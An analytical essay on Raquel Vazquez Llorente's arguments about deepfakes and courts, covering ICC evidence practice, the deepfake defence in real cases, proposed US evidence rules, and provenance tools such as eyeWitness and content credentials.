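# Raquel Vazquez Llorente on Generative AI and the Rules of Evidence in Courts

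## What does Vazquez Llorente think deepfakes change for courts?

Courts have accepted photographs, film and sound recordings as evidence for well over a century, and a growing share now comes from people's phones. Generative AI makes this material harder to trust. Almost anyone can use it to fabricate a convincing recording of something that never happened, and people incriminated by a real recording can claim that AI generated it. Raquel Vazquez Llorente, a Spanish lawyer, has written about both problems, mostly in relation to atrocity crimes (genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes) and above all the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries individuals for those crimes.

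In *Audiovisual Generative AI and Conflict Resolution*, Vazquez Llorente, Gildea and anlen (2024) use "synthetic media" for images, audio or video that someone has made or altered artificially, especially with AI. A "deepfake" is synthetic media that convincingly shows a person saying or doing something they did not. An AI-generated street scene is synthetic media but not a deepfake, while the fabricated video of President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian troops to surrender is both. Lawyers often use "deepfake" more loosely, for any AI fabrication that someone passes off as real.

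Vazquez Llorente came to the subject from work on making footage that courts can trust. She helped to build eyeWitness to Atrocities, an organisation that began inside the International Bar Association and developed a phone app for recording verifiable evidence. According to the Obama Foundation's profile *Raquel Vazquez Llorente*, she next represented the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) at the ICC in The Hague. She also sat on the Court's Technology Advisory Board. At WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, she led a team studying how generative AI affects trust in audiovisual media, according to Just Security's profile *Raquel Vázquez Llorente*. She has since left WITNESS, and by spring 2026 the speakers' agency Grupo BCC listed her, in *Raquel Vázquez*, as Europe lead on AI policy and governance for Google's Centers of Excellence. Her main writing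 on courts predates that job.

### Authentication, admissibility and weight

Suppose a prosecutor offers a phone video of soldiers shooting prisoners. Authentication means showing that the video is what the prosecutor says it is, including where and when it was filmed and which soldiers it shows. Admissibility is whether the court may consider the video. Weight is how much an admitted video counts towards proving that the killing happened and who did it. A court can admit a video and still give it almost no weight.

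The example resembles a real case. Footage from a soldier's phone in 2009 appeared to show the killing of Sri Lankan prisoners, and the Sri Lankan government replied that the killings were staged. Ashouri, Bowers and Warden (2014), in *The 2013 Salzburg Workshop on Cyber Investigations*, conclude from the dispute that an unaltered file can still show a staged scene, which is easy to overlook when discussing deepfakes.

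At the ICC, professional judges rather than a jury hear the evidence, decide on guilt and give written reasons. Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the Court, leaves admission largely to their discretion. They consider an item's probative value (how far it helps to prove a fact) and any prejudice it may cause to a fair trial. Ashouri and colleagues found that the judges must rule on admissibility in only two narrow situations, when evidence was obtained by violating the Statute or human rights and when it concerns a victim's or witness's sexual conduct. The judges also don't have to rule separately on authenticity. They may treat an item as authentic if the parties agree that it is genuine or if it looks reliable on its face. Otherwise, the proponent (the party offering it) can bring more information.

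The trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, showed how relaxed this is. The prosecution offered ten audio recordings of broadcasts about the conflict, and the defence questioned whether they were authentic. In 2012 the judges held that they could admit recordings that nobody had authenticated in court, since in-court authentication was only one of the factors they considered. They still excluded these recordings, because they wanted whole broadcasts rather than excerpts. The Court is stricter about how digital material is documented. Its e-court Protocol requires metadata that includes the identity of the source and the chain of custody, which is the documented history of who held an item and how they kept it. But the Protocol governs format and storage and doesn't settle what the material proves.

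International judges have tended to settle such questions by looking at evidence outside the file. In the *Karemera* case at the UN tribunal for Rwanda, prosecutors needed to date a video of a rally. The judges took the date from the transcript of a matching radio broadcast, which put the accused at the rally. Ashouri and colleagues found that the international courts rarely used digital material as direct proof and more often used it to corroborate other evidence, such as a live witness's testimony.

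In a US jury trial, the judge first decides whether the jurors may see an exhibit, and the party offering it must provide enough support for a reasonable juror to find it genuine. *Deepfakes in Court* (2024), a law review article on suspected AI material, proposes a hearing well before trial at which both sides argue about the item. The judge would then apply Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a court exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. If the judge admits the item, the jury would then see it and decide whether it is real.

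The claim that an exhibit is a deepfake therefore affects a case at different stages in the two systems. In an American court, it can keep the exhibit from the jury altogether. At the ICC, the exhibit will usually be admitted, and the judges will weigh the claim at the end of the case, when they assess the evidence as a whole. They could acquit partly because they half believed the claim, without having excluded any files.

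### Two predicted effects

Vazquez Llorente described the problem in *Deepfakes in the Dock* (2024), published in the American Bar Association's magazine *The SciTech Lawyer*. It opens with the 1869 fraud trial of William Mumler, a Boston engraver who sold "spirit photographs" of his sitters beside their dead relatives, apparently made by double exposure. Another photographer showed the court how easy the trick was by presenting a portrait he had faked of a client beside the ghost of Abraham Lincoln, but Mumler went free. Vazquez Llorente concludes that people trust an image that fits what they already believe, and that proving forgery is easy does not prove that a particular picture was forged.

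Vazquez Llorente predicts that if institutions do not respond to synthetic media, the number of fakes in atrocity cases will outgrow investigators' capacity to analyse what they receive, and guilty people will be acquitted because their lawyers can cast doubt on authentic evidence. The ICC prosecutor cannot avoid the first problem by looking only for useful material, because the Rome Statute obliges the office to investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally. The war in Syria had already led investigators to use software that recognises objects and compares frames, and she considers traditional verification no longer sufficient.

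Vazquez Llorente calls the dismissal of real content "the larger threat". She also takes seriously the more familiar fear that someone will frame an innocent person or invent an atrocity, but thinks this is less likely, judging by history and the ICC's case law. She warns that if general mistrust enters the courtroom, it may cast doubt on all digital recordings.

Her article argues for this ranking only briefly, but several reasons support it. It is easier to claim that a real video is fake than to make a forgery that survives comparison with witnesses, metadata and other people's footage. Starling Lab (2026), a research centre at Stanford, points out that lawyers who offer deepfakes also risk losing their licence to practise and the court's trust. It reports that very few deepfakes have turned up as evidence, and that in the few cases where people without lawyers tried to submit them, judges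 rejected them on familiar grounds. In a criminal trial, the defence also does not have to prove that a video is false, because reasonable doubt is enough for an acquittal.

The ranking is by frequency, though, not harm. Convicting an innocent person because of a forged video is arguably a worse failure than a judge wrongly discounting a real one, and she doesn't show otherwise.

Her examples come from politics more than from courts. In late 2018 the office of Ali Bongo, then president of Gabon, released a video of him, partly to answer rumours about his health. The opposition called it a deepfake, and an attempted military coup followed. Experts never fully agreed about the video. It was probably not a deepfake, but the suspicion that it was did damage anyway.

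Sudan is a less clear-cut case, and closer to the ICC's work. In August 2023 an anonymous TikTok account began posting what it called leaked recordings of Omar al-Bashir, the former president and the first person the ICC charged with genocide. The clips drew hundreds of thousands of views, and Vazquez Llorente and colleagues later reported that the campaign had used AI to impersonate him. WITNESS meanwhile received tips about two audio files and a video from official channels of the Rapid Support Forces or their leader. The ICC prosecutor is investigating alleged crimes by the Forces, a paramilitary group. Forensic experts saw no sign of AI manipulation in the files, but said their models are less accurate in languages other than English, and ordinary editing remained possible. These findings did not establish that the files were authentic, and a defence lawyer could make much of that uncertainty.

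Suspicion of AI can also distract people from other problems with a video. In Myanmar in 2021, a former chief minister confessed on camera to paying Aung San Suu Kyi in gold and cash, and people suspected a deepfake. Vazquez Llorente thinks he more likely spoke under duress. Duress would be just as serious a defect for a court, and a deepfake detector would not find it.

Her prediction about volume looks less secure than the one about denial. Later in 2024, she and her colleagues at WITNESS wrote that malicious actors' use of generative AI "remains limited". They complained that too much analysis focused on the number and realism of fakes, when a few very good ones at a critical moment could do the harm. They expected use to grow, which is consistent with her prediction, but the large volume of fakes was still a forecast.

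### Deniability, believability and the burden of proof

In June 2024 she developed the argument in *Truth, Trust, and AI*, an article in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy. Her co-author was very probably Yvonne McDermott Rees of Swansea University. The article presents findings from "our work with WITNESS and the TRUE project", and McDermott Rees is the principal investigator of TRUE (Trust in User-generated Evidence), according to her Just Security profile, *Yvonne McDermott*. User-generated evidence is material that people record on their own devices and that may end up in legal proceedings, such as a bystander's video of an air strike.

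The article distinguishes two dynamics. One is "plausible deniability", which builds on the "liar's dividend" that the American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described in 2018. They argued that wrongdoers can disown real recordings more easily as the public learns more about deepfakes. For example, a government can dismiss real video of its soldiers' abuses as AI-generated. When a party to a case makes such a claim to have genuine evidence excluded or doubted, lawyers call it the deepfake defence.

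"Plausible believability" is the reverse. Realistic fakes help supporters of a cause keep believing in it, because people examine unwelcome material more sceptically than material that fits their views. Mumler's clients were an earlier example. The two dynamics probably reinforce each other, since someone who wants to disbelieve a real video will more easily believe a claim that it is fake. Believability is much the harder of the two to study in courts, because the case file shows when a party claims a video is a deepfake but not when a judge or juror accepts a video because it fits their view of the war.

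Vazquez Llorente and her co-author are most concerned about the burden on people who document abuses. If these people must painstakingly prove every clip genuine while those implicated can simply allege fakery, the result is what the two call a new form of "epistemic injustice", in which the people with the least power are the least believed. Corroborating a video can mean tracing a second witness or going back to a dangerous place, which takes time away from documenting the next attack. A mistake can ruin a small organisation's reputation.

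The party offering evidence has always had to authenticate it, so deepfakes would change how much proof a sceptical court expects. The article bases its account of the wider loss of trust on WITNESS's consultations with grassroots groups in Latin America, Africa, the United States and South-East Asia. These groups know the work first-hand, but they would also benefit from a lighter burden, and the article doesn't measure how much extra time or money they spend because of the suspicion.

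### The deepfake defence in actual cases

The TRUE project set out to test almost exactly what Vazquez Llorente had predicted, that the main danger is probably courts dismissing real footage too easily, more than accepting fake footage. Its researchers are reviewing case law, interviewing legal professionals, running psychological experiments, and staging mock jury deliberations. She sits on the project's advisory board, so it is not fully independent of her, which makes it more telling that the early results on case law did not support her prediction. The Just Security article reports that in-depth reviews of international and domestic decisions found the deepfake defence "perhaps not as common as one might expect". Opponents challenge user-generated evidence in many ways, but relatively rarely suggest that AI produced it. The article doesn't give the number of cases reviewed, so it is unclear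 how rare such challenges are.

Its main exception comes from a European Court of Human Rights case, *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. One exhibit was a photograph that a Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, had posted to his profile on the social network VK, with a column of tanks passing behind him. It placed him and his unit at Pavlovka, a site of artillery attacks from Russia into Ukraine in 2014. There were two versions of the picture, one with the number 758 on a tank and one with the number missing.

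Russia argued that this pointed to manipulation. It also said that a faint halo around the soldier might indicate montage, and that the whole column might consist of copies of a single vehicle. In fact, Tarasov had replaced his original profile picture with a version that lacked the number. The Court's Grand Chamber accepted this explanation in its decision of November 2022. On the remaining objections, it said that indications of "potential" fakery fell "quite significantly short" of establishing fabrication.

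The case is a good example of judges staying calm when evidence is called fake, but it is a weak test of her prediction. Russia's objections, as the article recounts them, concerned montage and cloning, which are old editing tricks, and the events took place three years before deepfakes appeared. There had also been a real edit, and both versions were available for comparison. The Court asked whether Russia had established that the photograph was a fabrication. The same vague doubts that failed in this dispute between states might do better at the ICC, where a defendant would not have to establish fabrication and the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

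At the criminal trial of Guy Reffitt, who took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, his lawyer suggested that incriminating evidence might be a deepfake. The jury convicted Reffitt in March 2022, but jurors give no reasons. They may have rejected the suggestion, or ignored it because other evidence persuaded them.

The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, an account of TRUE's work, adds two American examples and describes all three as unsuccessful attempts to benefit from the liar's dividend. One of the added examples is a lawsuit over a Tesla car's driver-assistance system. The plaintiff asked Tesla to admit that a video of Elon Musk talking about the system's safety was genuine. Tesla declined, arguing that Musk's fame made him a likely target for deepfakes. The judge objected that any celebrity could then use the same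 excuse.

"Unsuccessful" is an odd description of the other example. Police in Pennsylvania arrested Raffaella Spone for harassment after claims that she had made deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals. The videos later turned out to be real, as McDermott Rees and Koenig recount in *Can't believe your eyes*. The false denial was eventually exposed, but only after it had led to Spone's arrest for a fabrication that never took place. Vazquez Llorente worries that this kind of lie will let guilty people escape, but here it harmed the person accused of making the fake.

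Later surveys of American practice agree that such cases are scarce. Audrey Mitchell, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, found very few cases affected by deepfake allegations and called the results in those few "staggeringly inconsistent". In June 2026, Starling Lab treated the deepfake defence as the one prediction that had come true, while the expected wave of forged exhibits had not arrived. That supports Vazquez Llorente's ranking of the two dangers, but it provides little evidence about the acquittals she forecast. None of the cases above involved an acquittal.

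The timing of these cases also weakens the reassurance. The Reffitt verdict came before ChatGPT was released, and the Strasbourg decision came in the month of its release, so both predate most of the cheap, easy tools on which her prediction depends. In *New Evidence, New Challenges*, a 2026 study based on interviews with ICC judges, McDermott Rees, Hausknecht and Liefgreen note that international trials tend to take place many years after the alleged crimes, so relatively few have yet relied on user-generated evidence. Defence lawyers at the ICC have therefore had few chances to call such evidence a deepfake.

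Case law also doesn't show what evidence was lost before trial. A prosecutor may leave out a video because its origin would be too hard to prove, or an activist may stop filming because nobody believes the footage. Vazquez Llorente's claim about the burden on documenters is mostly about such losses, so a review of decided cases cannot confirm or refute it.

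## Should the rules of evidence be amended?

Vazquez Llorente would rather change how judges apply the rules than change the rules themselves. She and Lindsay Freeman, of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, argued this in October 2021 in *How to Prepare the International Criminal Court for Our Digital Future*. They pointed out that the Court's founding texts date from the 1990s, before camera phones and YouTube, and that national legal systems had since reformed their rules while the Court had not. They thought the Court had to act, but not necessarily by amending the Rome Statute or the Rules of Procedure and Evidence, "which can be a difficult feat". Two-thirds of the member states must adopt any amendment to what the Statute says about evidence, and seven-eighths must then ratify it.

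Freeman and Vazquez Llorente preferred new readings of existing provisions. Article 56, for example, lets the Court collect evidence that may be gone by the time of a trial. They saw no reason to limit it to witness testimony and would also use it to preserve online material. They also wanted judges to interpret narrowly the prosecutor's duty to investigate both sides equally, so that investigators would not have to review millions of posts about one incident. Almost all of this concerns finding and keeping digital material, and the article barely discusses fabrication, so it shows Vazquez Llorente's general preference more than a considered view on deepfakes.

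She addressed deepfakes in the 2024 Just Security article, where she and her co-author noted that some lawyers wanted new evidence rules for AI, while others warned that a higher bar for admission could do harm. Their "middle ground" was for judges to set out what information should accompany audiovisual evidence, such as its metadata, its chain of custody, and how and where someone found it. According to Lee's *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026), Canada's judges have since received broadly similar, non-binding guidance.

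The proposal leaves open what a judge should do when the information is missing. Social media platforms usually strip metadata from uploads, and the person who filmed the footage may be dead or in hiding. If judges treat the guidelines as a checklist, they will make evidence harder to admit even though the rules haven't been amended.

### The American argument over a higher bar

In the United States, the argument is about specific wording. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, has worked on AI since 2023. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, described the state of that work in May 2026.

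Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the reasonable-juror test comes from Rule 901(a) and is a low standard. One witness is usually enough to meet it. The committee's minutes give the example of a witness who says he recognises the people in a video. That testimony would get the video to the jury even if the opponent had credible grounds for calling it a deepfake. But a well-made deepfake also shows recognisable people, so the testimony does little to rule one out.

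Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge at Duke University, want the rules to change. Grimm told Law360, in *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, that fake evidence is not new, but that more people can now produce it, and more convincingly, than ever before. The two proposed the original Rule 901(c), which the committee discussed in 2024. The opponent would have had to prove that an electronic item was more likely than not fabricated or altered. The proponent could still have gotten it admitted by showing that its probative value outweighed its prejudicial effect. This test is odd because a video the judge already considers probably fake has little probative value.

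Rebecca Delfino of Loyola Law School in Los Angeles proposes that the judge, instead of the jury, decide whether a recording is genuine and tell the jurors to accept that decision. This would also weaken the deepfake defence, since a lawyer could no longer invite jurors to disbelieve a recording that the judge had found genuine.

In 2020, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argued against a stricter standard for authenticating evidence. Courts have long dealt with forged documents, and she considers the existing rules flexible enough for deepfakes. A stricter standard would also make it harder to use genuine recordings. People who cannot pay for experts would presumably suffer most, a concern similar to Vazquez Llorente's about people who document abuses.

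Several committee members made similar arguments in May 2026, saying that trial judges know how to handle forgery and that anyone who offers a deepfake in court commits a crime. Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, feared that a special rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. The government has an interest here because prosecutors offer a lot of recorded evidence. The federal public defender on the committee disagreed with these members and wanted to publish the draft.

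The better argument for amendment comes from two cases described by Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor and the committee's reporter. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a possible deepfake that had not been sufficiently authenticated, and the dissent objected that proponents would now have to disprove fakery every time. A federal court in Virginia held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. The first court may have demanded too much proof of authenticity and the second too little. Capra said the draft rule would change both results.

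### What the drafts would require

The committee's current draft of Rule 901(c) differs a good deal from Grossman and Grimm's. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or partly, must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did, which is the same low standard that Rule 901(a) sets for proponents. If the opponent meets it, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at that point, because the witness may have been fooled too. If the judge admits the item, the opponent can still challenge it before the jury. The draft also requires opponents to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the court excuses them.

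The draft covers only generative AI, so the ordinary rule would still have applied to Russia's complaint at Strasbourg, which alleged montage and cloned tanks in the soldier's photograph. Furman wondered whether to cover every kind of fakery, which would avoid defining "generative AI". Capra had reservations, because a broader rule would unsettle established law in areas such as social media evidence.

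The committee disagreed about how hard it would be for the opponent to make the required showing. Shapiro asked how anyone could make it if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Capra answered that there may be other signs, such as the device a file came from. Furman worried that a defendant might meet the standard just by swearing that he is not the person in the video. Capra replied that a judge would still have to find such a statement sufficient. Both concerns seem logically right to me, since an honest victim of a perfect fake may have no evidence, and a guilty defendant can always sign a statement.

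A note attached to the draft deals with the liar's dividend separately. Judges can already use the Rule 403 test for unfair prejudice to exclude general evidence that nothing can be trusted any more. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019) an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. Courts also limit what lawyers can tell juries. In 2021 a federal court in New York set aside a judgment for the defendant because defence counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

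Proposed Rule 707 instead covers AI output that a party openly presents as AI output, such as a facial recognition match or a program's comparison of two artworks. If an expert relies on such output, Rule 702 already requires reliable methods, but a party can try to avoid that test by calling only the technician who ran the program. Rule 707 would apply equivalent reliability requirements when no expert testifies. Courts would not use it to decide whether a bystander's video is a deepfake, though it could apply if a party showed the jury a detection program's result for the video without calling an expert.

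The committee published a version of Rule 707 in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported it without reservation, 27 wanted revisions and 27 opposed it. The May 2026 revision replaces the term "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", adds a duty to give notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

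Neither draft is close to taking effect. Furman told the committee that Rule 901(c) could not take effect before 1 December 2028, even if it went out for public comment in summer 2026. Neither it nor the revised Rule 707, which needs a new round of comment, went out that summer. If they are published in summer 2027, the same timetable would have them take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

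The committee instead invited experts to its autumn meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account, reports that the panel included OpenAI and Meta employees, and that OpenAI's policy counsel did not expect science to provide a way to detect AI images. Rule 901(c) was still an unapproved working draft. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

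### How often do judges meet deepfakes?

The committee is waiting mainly because there have been few cases. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges and received 931 replies, a response rate of 45 per cent. Only 15 judges, or 1.6 per cent, said that a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake, and most of them had seen it once. Among judges with no such experience, 82 per cent would want some initial showing before they considered a claim of fabrication. A narrow majority of that group nevertheless thought the rules should change.

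Brinsa objects that a survey of challenges counts only what somebody noticed and chose to raise. Judges can't report a fake that fools everyone. The survey also left out state courts, including the family courts where one Virginia judge said fabricated images were common.

This objection matters less for Vazquez Llorente's main fear, because a litigant who calls a real video fake has to say so openly, usually in front of the judge, while a forged exhibit can pass unnoticed. The survey is therefore better evidence about the deepfake defence than about forgery, and it suggests that the defence was still rare in American federal courts. It doesn't show how often the 15 judges faced an actual forgery and how often they faced a false claim that real evidence was fake.

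The fakes that courts catch may be the least convincing ones. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California state case, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video of a supposed witness with a flat voice and oddly repetitive facial movements. The judge recognised it as a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025 without needing a new rule.

A federal case in Texas is more worrying. An informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual evidence that was good enough to get another person indicted. The government later dropped the charges against that person, and the informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. No court ruled on whether the evidence was authentic, and the rule-makers learned of the case because a judge mentioned it in the survey. As Brinsa stresses, nobody has established that AI produced the evidence. Draft Rule 901(c) would not have prevented the indictment,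 because the Federal Rules of Evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply to grand juries.

### Can judges and jurors tell the difference?

All these rules assume that the people who decide on authenticity can do it reasonably well. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested that assumption, and Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) gives their results. The researchers asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They performed at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text. Legal training did not help, and participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst.

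Participants were too quick to dismiss genuine video as fabricated, which Vazquez Llorente considers the greater of the two dangers. With images and audio, they made the opposite mistake and accepted too many fakes. Her ranking may therefore apply better to bystander video than to evidence such as a leaked recording of a commander's voice.

I would not lean heavily on the below-chance result.

With only 28 items, an average of seven per medium, a few misleading clips could have lowered the scores. People would get about half right by guessing. It is also easier to misclassify a clip than to misjudge an exhibit, because a court can ask who filmed the exhibit, who kept it and what else happened that day.

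The study still weakens the case for simply handing the decision to judges. Capra argued that judges, unlike jurors, see many cases and will gain experience. But if judges rely on their impression of a clip, there is little reason to expect them to do better than a jury. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier want courts to routinely consider technical screening, provenance, chain of custody and expert help, without treating any one tool as decisive. Their rule would start that inquiry when the opponent identifies a "specific, articulable basis" for believing that AI generated or materially altered the evidence. The proponent would then have to prove authenticity on the balance of probabilities. This looks easier for the opponent than draft Rule 901(c), since giving a specific reason may take less than producing evidence that could support a finding.

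### One video under four approaches

Suppose a bystander films a shell hitting a block of flats and sends the clip to a friend through a messaging app. The friend posts it online, and a human rights group downloads it. The bystander's phone is later lost. Prosecutors offer the video at the trial of an artillery commander, whose lawyers say that AI made it.

| Approach | What the defence must do | What the prosecution must show | Who decides |
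|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a) | Nothing, though it may offer evidence of fakery | Enough for a reasonable juror to find the video genuine | The judge screens it and the jury decides |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Present evidence that could support a finding of AI fabrication | If the defence does so, that the video is more likely than not authentic | The judge, then the jury if the video is admitted |
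| Wang, Cerrone and Sevier | Give a specific reason to believe AI made or materially altered it | If the defence does so, that the video is more likely than not authentic | The judge rules on admission |
| ICC | Nothing | No fixed standard for the video, but guilt beyond reasonable doubt | The judges, usually when they weigh all the evidence |

Under Rule 901(a), testimony from a neighbour who saw the strike and recognises the building could be enough to put the video before the jury. Draft Rule 901(c) would not change that if the defence called the video a deepfake without offering evidence.

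But the defence might point out that the clip has compression artefacts and no metadata, that nobody has the original file, and that nobody can document how the clip travelled from the bystander to the website. According to Brinsa, Capra proposed in September 2026 that the note to the rule list such facts as possible support for a challenge. All of them are normal in genuine footage that has passed through a messaging app. If a judge found them sufficient, prosecutors would have to prove the authenticity of many real war clips, and the neighbour's testimony would no longer ordinarily be enough. Prosecutors might need a second video of the blast, satellite images or an analysis of the crater. The Wang proposal could have this effect sooner.

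What starts the inquiry therefore matters more for the people Vazquez Llorente worries about than the standard of proof that follows. Capra's list also includes independent evidence that contradicts the item. A photograph showing the same building intact an hour after the supposed strike would be a much better reason to shift the burden than a missing timestamp.

At the ICC, the judges would probably admit the video and compare it with survivors' testimony, hospital records and damage to the building. If those agree, the prosecution may hardly need the video. If the video is the only evidence linking the shell to the commander's guns, unresolved doubt about it could lead to an acquittal. A stricter admission rule would not help much, because the same judges would still have to decide how much to believe the video. Vazquez Llorente's guidelines could help earlier, by prompting the human rights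 group to record where it found the video and ask the friend for the original message before anyone disputes the video.

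## What can provenance tools, detection software and expert witnesses prove?

The bystander's video of the shelling would have been much easier to defend if an app had preserved the original and recorded its history. Vazquez Llorente wants many more people to have such tools. She urges the ICC to invest in provenance infrastructure, detection technology and forensic expertise, and says that none of these will be enough on its own. Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what happened to it since. A good record can show that nobody has altered a file since a known moment. Detection software only estimates whether a file resembles the fakes its developers trained it on. Experts have to explain both kinds of result to judges and say how far to trust them.

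### How controlled capture works

For international criminal trials, she considers "controlled capture" the most useful form of provenance. It means recording with software that logs data at the moment of capture and then preserves the chain of custody. The eyeWitness to Atrocities app does this roughly as follows:

1. The user films inside the app rather than with the phone's ordinary camera. Meanwhile the app logs the time, the satellite location, and the mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks in range.
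2. The app computes a hash of the recording, which is a short string derived from every bit of the file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
3. The user uploads the encrypted file to a secure server, where eyeWitness computes the hash again. If the two match, the file did not change on the way.
4. eyeWitness stores the original, logs who handles it and can explain that record to a court.

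SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. The chance that an altered file has the same hash as the original is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so matching hashes show that the two files are identical.

These checks don't establish whether the recording shows a real event. Someone could open the app and film a screen playing an AI-generated massacre. The hashes would match, and the logged time and place would be correct for the room with the screen in it. The location would expose the forgery if the massacre had supposedly happened in another town, but not if it was supposedly next door. A staged killing, which is what Sri Lanka's government alleged, would pass all of these checks.

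A custody record also helps only if people trust whoever keeps it. In Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025), Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, said lawyers could claim that police body camera footage was tampered with even if it wasn't. He expected the claim to have some success in places where people distrust the police. An independent organisation is less open to this charge than a police force, but a defendant can still call it partisan if it exists to document atrocities.

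### The Congolese case

In 2024 Vazquez Llorente wrote that eyeWitness was the only off-the-shelf tool that met the criteria for controlled capture and had succeeded in court. She disclosed that she had helped set up the organisation behind it and was one of the lawyers on the first case to use its material.

That case was *Castro et Kizito*, named after the aliases of two commanders in the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu militia in eastern Congo. In September 2018 a military court in South Kivu province convicted both men of crimes against humanity for attacks on villages in 2012 and sentenced them to life in prison. Investigators had used the app to take photographs, including some of mass graves, and the court accepted the photographs as evidence.

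The app did not exist until 2015, so it could not have recorded the attacks. Its data tied each photograph to a place and a date, which helped to support the prosecution's account of where the graves were. The prosecution needed other evidence to identify the killers. The case shows that a court will accept this kind of record, but the record did not face a serious deepfake claim, because hardly anyone in 2018 would have suspected that a picture of a grave was AI-generated. The ICC is also not bound by what a Congolese military court accepted.

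Most of the detailed writing on the case comes from people who worked on it or with the organisations behind it. Vazquez Llorente, Chiara Gabriele and Kelly Matheson described it in *The Role of Mobile Technology in Documenting International Crimes* (2021). A year later, Vazquez Llorente and Wendy Betts, the director of eyeWitness, published *Coding Justice?*, on the trade-offs of using technology to document crimes in Ukraine. Vazquez Llorente's 2024 article cites *Coding Justice?* when it defines controlled capture. The director of eyeWitness and one of the people who set it up therefore helped to write the criteria that only eyeWitness met. The criteria are reasonable, since forensic laboratories also use hashes and custody logs, but Vazquez Llorente's claim that only one tool was suitable would be stronger if someone without ties to eyeWitness had made the comparison.

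### How content credentials differ

The better-known approach comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*. WITNESS is also a member. The coalition's standard lets a camera or an editing program attach "content credentials" to a file, which describe how someone made or changed it and include a hash of the content. The device or program signs these credentials with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature. If someone later crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, that program can add its own signed entry.

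The main difference from controlled capture is that nobody has to keep the original. The credentials travel with the file, and a social media platform that strips metadata can remove them. They may also start with an editing program rather than a camera, and then they don't cover how the picture was taken. Vazquez Llorente therefore says that most such tools provide helpful markers but have "crucial limitations from a litigation point of view".

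A valid signature proves only that a particular key signed a set of statements, and those statements can be false. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its C2PA certificates after a photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode of its Z6III camera would put a valid signature on a picture taken with another camera.

### Footage without a record

Vazquez Llorente stresses that the practical limit is adoption, since the bystander must have installed the app before the shell lands and must think of opening it. She also wants training for people filming, so they know what a case requires, and for people receiving the files, so they can interpret the metadata. Even an authenticated video of smoke over a roof is of little use if the prosecution needs to know which direction the shell came from.

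Perpetrators and their comrades often film their own crimes, as a soldier apparently did in Sri Lanka, and the photograph in the Strasbourg case came from a Russian soldier's profile. Such material is important, but the people who record it will not use eyeWitness, an app designed to help prosecutors. Courts will have to authenticate it in other ways, however many activists install the app.

Riana Pfefferkorn worries that once provenance tools become familiar, people from poorer backgrounds, who are already less likely to be believed, could lose further credibility because their genuine recordings lack credentials. In a talk summarised in Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026), she contrasted people who own $9,000 cameras with C2PA and people with ordinary smartphones. Lawyers could add to the problem by teaching jurors to distrust any image without credentials, which Starling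 Lab calls the "Reverse CSI Effect".

The price in her example is becoming less of an obstacle. The eyeWitness app is free, and in 2025 Google began attaching content credentials to photographs taken with the camera app on its Pixel 10 phones. But her objection doesn't depend on price alone. People who have old phones, or who would be in danger if soldiers found a documentation app on them, will still produce files without a provenance record. As credentials become more common, their absence may look more suspicious. This is a problem for Vazquez Llorente, because the tools she recommends could add to the burden on the people she wants to protect. ICC judges could reduce the risk by treating a good record as a reason to believe a video, without treating a missing one as a reason to doubt it.

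### Why detection software should sort files

Investigators may use software that looks for traces of AI in files that arrive without a record. Vazquez Llorente thinks it will be most useful for triage, the first sorting of a large collection, and does not expect it to give conclusive answers about individual files.

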